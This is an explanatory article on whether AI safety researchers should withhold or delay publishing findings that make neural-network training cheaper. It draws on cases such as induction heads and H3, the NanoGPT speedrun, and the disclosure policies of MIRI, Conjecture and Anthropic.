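# Withholding or delaying publication of training-efficiency findings by safety researchers

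## What is a training-efficiency finding, and why might a safety researcher withhold one?

A training-efficiency finding is a result that lets a developer reach the same model performance with less computation, data or money. Companies and universities often publish such results, but some researchers who study neural networks to make AI safer keep them inside their organisation, release them late, or tell only people they trust, so as not to speed up AI development. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it counted work that makes language models more efficient as capabilities research, and generally did not publish it because it did not want to speed up AI progress. *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), from the smaller AI safety company Conjecture, presumes that even a theory that leads to faster training is dangerous. Both companies were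 trying to limit capabilities externalities, the unintended ways safety research helps make AI systems more capable.

### Compute, loss and scaling laws

To train a neural network, a developer repeatedly adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds to an input) until its outputs fit the training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip that performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about what 53,000 of those chips would perform in a week at full speed. Training compute for the most compute-intensive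 models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are. A language model assigns a probability to each word fragment that might come next, and its loss is low if it gave a high probability to the fragment that actually came next. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, but the two are only loosely related, and particular skills can appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly.

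Scaling laws are fitted curves that relate loss to compute. A common form is

loss = E + A · C^(−α)

where C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of training removes, and A and α are constants estimated from experiments. The exponent makes progress expensive. If α were 0.1, halving the part of the loss above the floor would take about a thousand times the compute. A developer facing that curve can buy more chips or find a better method.

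### The efficiency gain m

A training-efficiency finding with an efficiency gain of m lets a developer reach the same performance with 1/m of the compute. For example, if the old method reaches a loss of 2.5 with 10²⁴ FLOP and m = 2, the new method needs only 5 × 10²³ FLOP to reach the same loss.

The developer can train the same model with less compute, or use the full 10²⁴ FLOP and get the model that the old method would have produced with 2 × 10²⁴. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic progress in both ways, as falling compute for a fixed capability and as rising capability for a fixed compute budget. More actors can reach a given level of performance when it takes less compute (the access effect), and each actor gets higher performance from an unchanged budget (the performance effect).

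The value of m can depend on the compute budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function f(C), where training with the new algorithm on C/f(C) operations matches training with the old one on C operations. So m is the value of f at one budget. It may be larger at large budgets than at small ones, in which case the gain is scale-dependent. Separate gains also don't simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues combined a set of improvements, the overall gain was 7.9, while the product of the individual gains was 21.7.

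Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives a simple example: if each year's innovations halve the compute needed for some fixed performance, effective compute doubles every year, even on the same hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) gave an early estimate that effective compute for the largest experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. Raw compute accounted for a factor of 300,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 25.

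Researchers disagree about how fast algorithms are now improving. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that better pre-training methods alone double effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates of the yearly reduction in required compute that range from 3-fold to 60-fold. Judging how much one withheld finding matters requires comparing it with this background rate, which is uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

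### The main kinds of finding

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's measured error into changes to its parameters. AdamW was the standard choice for years. Muon, a newer optimiser, rescales each update so that a few directions do not dominate it. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that Muon was about twice as computationally efficient as AdamW, so m ≈ 2. Large developers adopted it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the Chinese models GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models pre-trained with Muon.

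The number has not held up well in independent tests. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW as carefully as ten rivals. The best rivals, including Muon, gave speedups over AdamW of 1.4 times on models with 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Many of the larger claims came from weak baselines. Correcting only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe gave a twofold speedup. Results also depend on whether optimisers are compared by data used or by elapsed time. In the small-scale tests of *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every main comparison on equal data, but AdamW led on language models when measured by elapsed time, because Muon's own calculations took up over half of the training time.

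A second kind of finding is a better learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and developers commonly raise it briefly and then lower it to a tenth of its peak. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) lowered it in a straight line to zero instead. Their 610-million-parameter model, trained on 80 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, reached a lower loss than a model of the same size trained on 200 tokens per parameter under the usual schedule. Changing the schedule therefore cut training compute by 60%, which is an m of at least 2.5.

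Changes to architecture, the way a network's parts fit together, have produced the largest efficiency gains on record. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time. The Transformer replaced them. In experiments with very small models, Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the gain grew with scale. Most of the other changes they tested each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

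Data selection saves compute by leaving out text that a model would learn little from. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) cites removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data as an example of an easy gain that the field has already used up. Estimates of the total savings from data selection go up to threefold, but Gundlach and colleagues judged them too uncertain to include in their totals.

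Some findings concern the transfer of settings from small models to large ones. The best learning rate for a small network is usually wrong for a large one, and searching at full size would require many full-size training runs. A line of theory called tensor programs lets developers extrapolate some settings across sizes. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) combines one product of that theory, the maximal-update parametrization, with Muon, and reports close to negligible tuning overhead. Most of the saving comes from trial runs the developer no longer needs.

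### Why safety research can produce these results

Training dynamics is the study of how a network's parameters, loss and behaviour change during training. Safety researchers care about it because they want to know when an unwanted tendency forms, what in the data or the procedure caused it, and whether a result from a small model will hold for a large one. Anthropic named the study of how AI systems learn and generalise among the research directions it found most exciting.

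But the same study can also show why learning is slow. The updates may be too small in some directions because larger ones would make training unstable in others. Noise may drown out the signal late in the run. Half of the examples may repeat what the network has already learned. A researcher who identifies the cause often also knows what to change.

The straight-line schedule shows how close an understanding of training can be to an efficiency finding. Bergsma and colleagues interpreted AdamW training as a running average over past updates. Early on, the network has to move away from its random starting point, which favours a high learning rate. Later, it does better to average over many updates so that their noise cancels, which favours a low one. Lowering the rate in a straight line to zero balances the two. Bergsma and colleagues, who work at the AI chip maker Cerebras Systems, were looking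 for efficiency. But a safety researcher who had worked out only the running-average interpretation, perhaps to learn how much a finished model retains from its early training, would have had most of the recipe without looking for it.

The link between understanding a model and training it more efficiently does not always hold. An explanation of why a model started to flatter its users may contain nothing that would shorten training. Many efficiency gains also come from trial and error, without an explanation of why they work.

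### What makes a finding an infohazard

The word "infohazard" goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. AI safety discussions often use the short form more narrowly, for true information whose spread could do harm by speeding up AI capabilities.

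Three of Bostrom's categories describe how harmful information spreads. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a pathogen's genome or, in the case of training efficiency, working code for a fast optimiser. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as "lower the learning rate all the way to zero", for which a capable reader can work out the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a known idea as especially potent. For example, if a respected laboratory lets slip that it uses a neglected published method, competitors may reread the paper.

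Faster training fits best under what Bostrom called a development hazard, in which progress in a field creates capabilities with bad consequences, regardless of who is competing. He distinguished this from the business risk that a rival obtains a firm's intellectual property. In practice the two overlap. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models of its time, would have a commercial reason to keep its efficiency findings secret even if it had no concern about safety, and outsiders cannot easily tell which motive explains the secrecy. Bostrom warned that restrictions on information have often served special interests.

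He thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist, because the benefits of knowledge outweigh the harm. He also noted that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can backfire, since an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable.

### The argument for withholding

The case for keeping a particular finding back rests on four premises. Each is a claim about the world that someone could test.

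1. *The finding speeds up AI.* The gain has to be real and has to survive at the scale of the largest runs, and other developers have to adopt it. Independent replication can check a good deal of this. A finding with m = 2 saves half of the compute, while one with m = 1.1 saves 9%, and the evidence on Muon covers that whole range. There is also a reason to think the effect could compound. Tadepalli simulated whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration with no extra chips or staff. It never happened in the fifth of his simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and it happened in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. His model concerns the compute for running AI researchers, not for training them, but he takes his rates from the literature on algorithmic progress.

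2. *Less time means less safety work.* If powerful systems arrive sooner, researchers have had fewer years to learn how to control them, and governments fewer years to prepare. *The Closing Window* adds that regulators who watch large computing clusters lose their grip once a dangerous model fits on a small, unmonitored one. Against this, Anthropic argued that many serious safety problems might only show up in systems near human level, and that some safety methods only work on large models. Work of that sort cannot start early, however much time there is. To test the premise, one would go through the lines of safety research and ask which are short of time and which are waiting for stronger models.

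3. *Others would not soon have it anyway.* The time between a withheld discovery and the moment others have the same finding is the rediscovery lag, L. If another group publishes the same schedule four months later, four months is the most that secrecy could have bought. The dates of past independent discoveries are evidence here.

4. *Secrecy costs less than it saves.* Safety researchers elsewhere cannot build on a result they have never seen, and nobody outside can check it. Had Muon stayed secret, its discoverers might have gone on believing in a twofold gain, and guarding it, without the outside test that found 1.1 at the larger scale. This premise is the hardest to measure, though one can at least trace what published findings of the same kind went on to contribute to safety work.

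The benefit of withholding a finding is roughly the product of the speed-up, the rediscovery lag and the value of extra time, so if any one of them is close to zero, the benefit is too. For example, a finding that three other groups are about to publish is hardly worth withholding, even if the speed-up is enormous. But people who think human extinction is at stake will accept a small benefit as sufficient, provided the downsides are smaller still.

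### Four ways to withhold

"Withholding" covers at least four acts, and an argument for one may not apply to the others. One is deciding never to publish. Anthropic's statement about capabilities research comes close to this, because it included no date or condition for release.

A researcher can also delay publication. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began to deploy it when the gap to the public state of the art had narrowed. The same logic applies to a finding. If others will catch up anyway, delaying publication loses little compared with permanent secrecy. Delay also keeps the choice open because, as Conjecture notes in its policy, a secret can be published later but publication can't be undone.

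Selective sharing means disclosing a finding only to a limited group of trusted people or organisations who understand that they are not to pass it on. This keeps some of the scientific benefit, since colleagues can check and use the work, but each additional member adds to the risk of a leak.

Finally, a researcher can publish only part of the work, such as the safety result without the training recipe. How well this works depends on whether the hazard comes from details such as data or code, or from the idea itself. Withholding optimised code may leave a competitor with months of engineering to do. But if a paper describes how a new schedule changes what a network learns and omits only that training also finished sooner, any reader who tries the schedule will see the speedup in the loss curve.

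## Has safety research produced efficiency gains worth withholding?

Withholding findings can slow AI progress only if safety researchers sometimes discover ways to make training more efficient. The usual example is a 2022 Anthropic paper on how language models use context. The designers of two later architectures, H3 and Hyena, drew on it. The 2020 paper on scaling laws may be a second example. It had a far larger effect, but the case for calling it safety research is much weaker.

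### Induction heads

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a trained network's parameters and internal activity to work out what it computes. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) gave safety as their reason for doing this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, since understanding the structures that produce a model's outputs might let researchers fix present safety problems and anticipate those of stronger models.

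They studied induction heads, a small mechanism inside Transformers. A Transformer's attention layers let each token draw on information from earlier tokens, and each layer contains several attention heads that do this in parallel. An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If "Mrs Dalloway" appeared on the first page and the model has now reached another "Mrs", the head raises the probability of "Dalloway". It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which copies into each position information about the token just before it. The induction head uses that information to find the token that followed the earlier "Mrs", and copies it forward.

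Olsson and colleagues followed 34 Transformers through training. Induction heads formed early, during a short phase visible as a bump in the loss curve. In the same phase, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text (in-context learning). When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted to that time too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was only correlational.

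This was a study of training dynamics with a stated safety purpose, and it contained no recipe for cheaper training.

### H3

Attention takes a lot of compute on long texts because it compares every token with every other, so doubling the length quadruples that part of the work. State space models instead carry a running summary of the text forward from token to token, and their compute grows roughly as n log n for a text of n tokens, rather than n². In 2022, however, they were clearly worse than Transformers at language.

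To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, gave small two-layer models two toy tasks. They cited Olsson and colleagues for the claim that such tasks account for most of a Transformer's in-context learning. In the induction task, a special marker appears somewhere in a string of random letters and again at the end, and the model has to produce the letter that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and has to answer "2".

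Attention solved both tasks, and the existing state space models failed. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models could not remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens across the text, and designed the H3 layer to do both. One part of the layer shifts its memory along by one step, so that it holds the previous token. A multiplication then lets the current token through only if the previous one was the right key. A second part stores whatever came through for the rest of the text, and a final multiplication releases it when the key appears again. This process closely resembles the two steps of an induction head.

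They then trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. Perplexity is a transformed version of the loss, and lower is better.

| Layer type | Induction task (% correct) | Associative recall (% correct) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older) | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
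| Attention (Transformer) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces plus two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 plus two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

On its own, H3 closed most of the gap to the Transformer. The headline result was a hybrid of H3 with two attention layers, which beat the Transformer by one point. The older Gated State Spaces layer had failed the toy tasks, but with two attention layers it came within 0.2 points of the H3 hybrid. Without attention, H3 was 3.0 points better than Gated State Spaces.

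Fu and colleagues reported that a hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer, and that H3 trained 4 to 8 times as fast as attention on long sequences. Much of the training speed came from FlashConv, a way of running the calculation efficiently on graphics chips, which works for any state space model and is unrelated to induction heads. They did not measure how much less compute H3 needed to match a Transformer's performance, so their results do not provide a value for m.

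### Hyena

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised the H3 layer and dropped attention altogether. They also made the toy tasks harder, with longer sequences and larger vocabularies, and found that the designs that did best on these tasks also did best on real text. A designer who can rank architectures on a toy task needs fewer expensive training runs.

With 355 million parameters and 15 billion training tokens, Hyena reached a perplexity of 9.2, compared with 9.1 for a Transformer. Hyena used 3.93 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the Transformer used 4.77 × 10¹⁹, about 1.2 times as much (m ≈ 1.2). At the smaller size tested, the two used nearly the same compute.

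Even the factor of 1.2 applies only to the number of operations, and Hyena used the chips less efficiently than attention did. At the training length of 2,048 tokens, its running time was only about level with that of ordinary attention. It overtook a well-optimised version of attention between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and was 100 times as fast at 64,000.

The saving also depends on the width of the model and the length of the texts. Hyena avoids only the work of comparing tokens with each other, which grows as n²d for a text of n tokens and a model of width d. Most of the remaining work grows as nd². The ratio of the two is proportional to n/d, so the saving shrinks as models get wider and grows as texts get longer. If Hyena saves 20% at one width, it would save only 2 or 3% in a model ten times as wide trained on texts of the same length. A frontier developer in 2023 would have had little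 reason to switch to Hyena for ordinary pre-training, but more reason if it wanted models that could read whole books.

### How much of this came from interpretability?

Some efficiency research did draw on interpretability work. Fu and colleagues described their toy tasks as inspired by Olsson and colleagues, and Poli and colleagues described theirs as grounded in mechanistic interpretability. But Fu and colleagues credited one of their tasks, associative recall, to a 2016 paper, published six years before the work on induction heads. Their layer took its overall form from linear attention, an older attempt to reduce the computation that attention requires, and its components from earlier state space models. The interpretability work added a reason to believe that a toy task from 2016 mattered for real language. That helps researchers choose what to build, but somebody else might have discovered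 it by trying the task and noticing that it predicted performance.

Neither architecture replaced the Transformer. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (November 2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues still called Transformers the dominant architecture for language. But the wider family continued to develop. Mamba, a 2023 state space model co-developed by one of H3's two lead authors, became popular, and several developers have since released models that mix Mamba layers with attention, much as the best version of H3 did. It is hard to say what share of those later models' savings can be traced to a paper about induction heads.

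### The 2020 scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived scaling laws for parameters and data as well as compute, and found that some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Details such as the network's width or depth mattered little within a wide range. They concluded from the curves that the best use of a fixed compute budget was to train a very large model on a relatively modest amount of data and stop well before it had finished improving.

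OpenAI's GPT-3 followed within months and fits that advice. It had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two tokens per parameter. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla work shifted the advice towards smaller models and more data. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines the discrepancy between the two.

The allocation rule is a training-efficiency finding in the ordinary sense. I suspect the curves themselves mattered more, and the definition of m excludes their effect. A company that can predict what it will get for a hundred times the compute has a reason to buy that much. This speeds up AI progress even though the company's methods are no more efficient than before.

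It is unclear whether "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) counts as safety research. Its abstract gives no safety motive. All ten authors worked at OpenAI, one of them also at Johns Hopkins University. Several later left to found Anthropic, and five co-wrote the induction heads paper, but what people did later is weak evidence of their earlier motives. The published record shows at most that people who cared about safety, or soon would, helped produce one of the most consequential capabilities results of the decade.

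The paper was also useful to safety research. In their study of induction heads, Olsson and colleagues took their definition of in-context learning from it, and measured the ability by comparing a model's loss late in a text with its loss near the beginning. If Kaplan and colleagues had kept the work secret, Olsson and colleagues would have needed a different definition.

### Cheaper training in 2025

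A more recent example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model of GPT-2's smallest size, 124 million parameters, to a fixed loss on eight graphics chips as quickly as possible. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, the records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

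*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a 2025 forum post by one of the contributors, describes how some of the records came about. The contributor noted that several heads in a Transformer tend to become "previous token heads", which always fetch the token one position back, as the first head in an induction circuit does. Attention is a wasteful way to do this, so the contributor added a component that uses little compute to mix a little of the previous token directly into each position. This saved about 1.5 seconds of a run that by then took about 140.

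Another improvement came from studying how the model perfectly predicted the string "stickygooeycreamychewy" the second time it appeared. The contributor learned something about the last layer from this and used it to extend how far back the model could attend after training. That change was one of several to the attention window that together saved about 4 seconds. A gate that reduced "attention sinks", in which heads with nothing useful to retrieve put their weight on the first token, saved another half second.

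Even if all 6 seconds are credited to interpretability, m is only about 1.04. METR also warned that training at this size probably looks very different from training at 100 billion parameters and above. The contributor was a hobbyist who did not work in AI and was trying to make training faster. The straight-line learning-rate schedule from Cerebras, a much larger gain from 2025, did come from studying training dynamics, but that work was also meant to make training faster. No public case has come to light from 2025 or 2026 in which a safety team's work on interpretability, data attribution (tracing a model's behaviour to particular training examples) or training dynamics made a large model substantially cheaper to train.

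The post still started an argument about whether it belonged on a forum devoted largely to AI safety. One commenter objected to any advance in open capabilities research, however small. Another had followed the field closely for years and had deliberately kept their own ideas about it offline. The contributor thought the large laboratories were far ahead of anything in the post, and compared the worry to asking whether a school chemistry lesson would encourage nuclear weapons.

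The public cases set a lower bound on the efficiency gains safety research has found, because outsiders cannot count any that were kept secret. Anthropic and Conjecture both adopted policies under which they would have kept a threefold gain secret.

### The dispute over what the record shows

H3 worried some safety researchers when it came out, which led Hobbhahn and Chan to write *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023). They concluded that work on interpreting concrete networks had led to very few capability gains that would not have happened anyway, and that most advances had come from high-level insights and trial and error rather than a detailed understanding of what networks do.

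They did not find the lack of gains very reassuring. They thought better interpretability tools would probably help capabilities about as much as they helped safety, so it might only mean that interpretability was too far behind to be useful for either. They suggested showing work with high capabilities potential to a few trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely.

Lucius Bushnaq, one of the researchers whose opinions they collected, put the point more strongly. He thought the field had barely begun to understand how networks work internally. He estimated that aligning a model and detecting deception in it would require understanding networks well enough to write a program about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training. Developers had found current architectures largely by guesswork, so he saw little reason to think those architectures were near the limit of what the hardware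 and data allow. Someone who understood a model that well would probably see how to build a much better one.

This argument is hard to test, because interpretability's small contribution to capabilities so far is what we would expect if it were true. But if interpretability is too weak to help capabilities, it is also too weak to help much with safety, and there is little worth withholding yet. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agreed that the field had had little impact on either capabilities or safety because it was not yet very good. Unlike Bushnaq, he concluded that the field should be large and open so that it could improve. He took direct effects on capabilities seriously, giving induction heads as an example, but thought that trying to trace indirect effects would paralyse people.

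Other safety researchers think measurement can separate the two kinds of progress. A researcher applies a technique to a model and measures both safety, such as how reliably the technique detects planted hidden behaviour, and general capability, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. If safety improves and general capability stays flat, they count the technique as having no capabilities externality. In line with this view, Stephen Casper, whom Hobbhahn and Chan also asked, observed that many methods for making networks more interpretable, such as forcing information through a narrow bottleneck, also make them worse at their task.

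I think testing whether a finding makes a model more accurate works for techniques but not for explanations. The induction heads paper made no model more accurate, so it would have been cleared for publication, yet nine months later Fu and colleagues were using it to design an architecture. The test only measures a method's effect on the model being studied, so it can't address the concern about how readers will use the idea.

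The disagreement continued under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3. Its author expected neither H3 nor Hyena to shorten AI timelines by much, but took the example as evidence that understanding does lead to capability gains. Chan replied that he knew of no real capability advance from interpretability, and especially none that had persisted with scaling. But he also thought that so few advances of any kind persist that we can learn little from each failure, and that a single success could matter a great deal.

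Another commenter thought interpretability as a whole was probably harmful. The commenter argued that it had led to just as few improvements in alignment, and that many more papers used it for capabilities. Since alignment is harder and has fewer people working on it, most general-purpose insights would serve capabilities. The commenter was more hopeful about work aimed narrowly at models' values. One reply pointed out that if capability gains are easy to come by, one more route to them adds little, whereas a single workable approach to a hard alignment problem might be worth a lot.

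Some people cite the same cases to the field's credit. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford blog post, answers the complaint that interpretability has led to no major innovations with a list that includes H3, better vision Transformers, and a 2013 image classifier that was the best of its time. Defenders of interpretability have a reason to count generously, and "better state space models" are a smaller achievement than better models overall. But the classifier is evidence that looking inside networks has improved the state of the art at least once.

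### What would settle it

If Bushnaq is right, interpretability tools should produce larger and more frequent efficiency gains as they improve. The speedrun is a convenient place to check this, because every record comes with its code changes, a description, and often the papers that inspired it. Someone could go through all 77 records and mark which began with an observation about the inside of the model, then see whether that share is growing and whether those gains hold at larger scale. If the tools kept improving and the share stayed near zero, his explanation would become hard to defend.

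An experiment could provide better evidence of causation. Two engineering teams would get the same compute and the same few months to make training more efficient, but only one would get a set of new interpretability results. The difference between their values of m would measure how much the results helped a capable reader, which the test on a single model can't do. If results that clearly helped with safety repeatedly gave the team that received them no advantage, there would be a much stronger case that safety benefits can be separated from efficiency gains. Large gains may be rare, though, so a handful of trials could easily miss them.

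Neither method would reveal what organisations have already withheld. Learning that would require Anthropic or Conjecture to publish a list of any findings they withheld, with the date and measured gain for each, once others had found the same things and secrecy no longer served a purpose.

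## How do nondisclosure policies and infohazard reviews work?

A few safety organisations have published their rules for withholding findings. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, announced a policy in November 2018. Conjecture published a much more detailed one in July 2022, and Anthropic described its practice in a few sentences in March 2023. The three organisations would give quite different instructions to a researcher who happened to find a faster way to train networks.

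### Nondisclosure by default at MIRI

In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety. Most research institutes publish a result unless somebody objects, but under MIRI's policy a result that nobody had time to assess would remain secret.

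The announcement explains the reasons at length but gives little detail about procedure. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, signed it and wrote that he was trying to convey his beliefs, not to make an argument that would persuade every rational reader.

MIRI had been cautious before 2018 too. Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled that it had "tried paranoidly" to ensure that its theory of logical induction was safe to release. Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and it involved no practical engineering. After the change in 2018, researchers had to worry about an idea's dangers only before making it public, not before telling their colleagues.

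The policy mainly covered conceptual work. MIRI was pursuing what it called deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a subject without talking nonsense. Soares gave the example of infinity, which baffled the best mathematicians of 1700 but which he could think about clearly at twenty. He wanted the same clarity about words like "optimisation" as applied to AI.

One of the new projects looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters to reduce its error. MIRI wanted methods whose workings people could follow from the start. It was not trying to beat existing machine learning on computational efficiency, and Soares expected that most outsiders would see no practical use in the work. He said that MIRI was "not particularly focused on deep neural networks". A nondisclosure policy for research like this would seldom have applied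 to a training-efficiency finding, and most of the results it covered would have had no m to measure.

Several of MIRI's reasons for the policy had nothing to do with infohazards. Writing papers takes time, and MIRI thought it was in a hurry. Soares also doubted that outsiders would get much from its half-finished ideas. He compared them to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who could only convey his discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. Other scientists could reasonably wait for the equations. So MIRI's policy is weak evidence that it had anything dangerous to hide.

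The comparison with Faraday is also hard to reconcile with the fear of speeding up AI. If an idea is too muddled for a sympathetic safety researcher to use, a company trying to build stronger models probably can't use it either. By contrast, a competent engineer can try a training-efficiency finding, such as a new learning-rate schedule, within days of reading about it.

### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

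MIRI explained its worry about capabilities with two examples from mathematics. The first was interval arithmetic, a way of keeping track of rounding errors. Ordinarily, a computer asked for a square root returns a single number that may be slightly off. In interval arithmetic, it takes lower and upper bounds on the input and returns lower and upper bounds on the square root. If x is between 2 and 3, √x is between 1.41 and 1.74. Interval arithmetic took careful thought to develop, but it doesn't make any calculation faster. If MIRI's insights turned out to be like that, they would make AI safer without making it more capable, and MIRI would want to spread them as widely as possible.

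The second example was probability theory. It was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, although it isn't enough on its own to recognise a cat in a photograph, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much. Publishing a similar insight about alignment might lead to new capabilities research years later, and MIRI was much less sure that publishing it would do good.

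Soares thought it was very difficult to tell in advance which kind of insight one has. Because it can take years to see where an idea leads, he concluded that MIRI should be conservative and delay releases, possibly for a very long time. Keeping results internal also let MIRI decide later which ones to develop and whom to tell. He acknowledged that delaying a release would leave others less time to build on the result and make it more likely that someone else would find it independently first.

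Training-efficiency findings lack much of this uncertainty. A schedule that reaches the same loss with half the compute is clearly useful to developers, and the open questions are how large m is at scale and how soon others will find the schedule. MIRI's argument applies better to the explanations that come before such findings. Given how H3's designers used the induction heads paper, a reader who accepts MIRI's reasoning would have wanted to delay publishing that paper.

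It is hard to know how long to withhold a finding. MIRI wrote that many insights near alignment are "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless", and nobody can prove that an idea will never contribute to capabilities. Failing to find a dangerous use for an idea within a year is some evidence that it is harmless, but a handful of people looking in their spare time will miss most of what a whole field would find.

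MIRI also thought publishing its ideas would be less dangerous if current deep learning was already close to producing powerful AI, because the ideas would take years to influence capabilities research. This argument does not apply to efficiency findings such as a faster training schedule, which a developer could use in its next large run.

### Do closed rooms help people think?

MIRI's most unusual reason was psychological. According to Soares, many of its researchers shied away from ideas unless they had thought through the effects on capabilities, which they usually hadn't, because doing so is a lot of work. He feared that this cut them off from a wide range of ideas that might include most of the insights they were looking for. Researchers who let themselves have only ideas that are fine to share with everybody also lose those that are probably, but not certainly, safe.

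To remedy this, MIRI set up closed retreats and rooms, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside except perhaps after a long bureaucratic process and with everyone's active support. Researchers reported that they could think more freely there and that their brainstorming went further and wider. Soares said he had felt the inhibition too. He attributed it partly to people spending more attention than they realise on imagining how their work will look to others, and noted that many startup founders find secrecy useful for the same reason.

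The claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It consists of reports from people who already believed their ideas might be dangerous, and the announcement gives no numbers and no comparison with similar retreats where participants were free to talk afterwards. Closed retreats also have advantages that don't depend on secrecy. During the pandemic, some of MIRI's staff moved to quieter, more rural places to live and work together, and many of them reported surprisingly large benefits. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) attributed these benefits partly to the quiet, and suggested that much of the energy of short research retreats comes from their being novel and temporary.

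If nondisclosure frees researchers to follow any idea, as MIRI claimed, it also produces more findings that need protecting. Researchers with that freedom will sometimes discover faster ways of training networks, which they would otherwise have avoided. MIRI accepted this because it wanted the alignment insights and planned to deal with any other findings before release. The tradeoff would be worse for an organisation that leaks.

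### How MIRI's programme ended

In December 2019, MIRI reported "steady progress" on its new research directions but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. This was partly because they thought the field faced a deadline and the work was going too slowly to be worth continuing. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved on to different experiments.

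Soares was unsure whether the project failed because of how MIRI had carried out the work, the difficulty of the problem, or the underlying theory. He did not list secrecy as a possible cause, and it is impossible to establish what part it played. MIRI had predicted in 2018 that secrecy would reduce useful feedback from outside, among other drawbacks. Outside readers might have helped if the theory was flawed, but most research programmes with aims this ambitious also fail when they publish their work.

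Most of MIRI's other research was also nondisclosed by default. In 2020 it did publish Cartesian frames, a mathematical framework for describing the boundary between an agent and its environment, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses under consideration. MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research overall.

Evan Hubinger was an exception in practice. Much of his work at MIRI in 2020 was public, including an overview of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI, two new proposals for making AI safe through debate, and mentoring two researchers who also wrote publicly. His overview covered prosaic alignment, the attempt to make AI safe when it is built with roughly existing machine learning methods. It even scored the proposals on training competitiveness, or roughly how much more a safe method would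 cost to train than its rivals.

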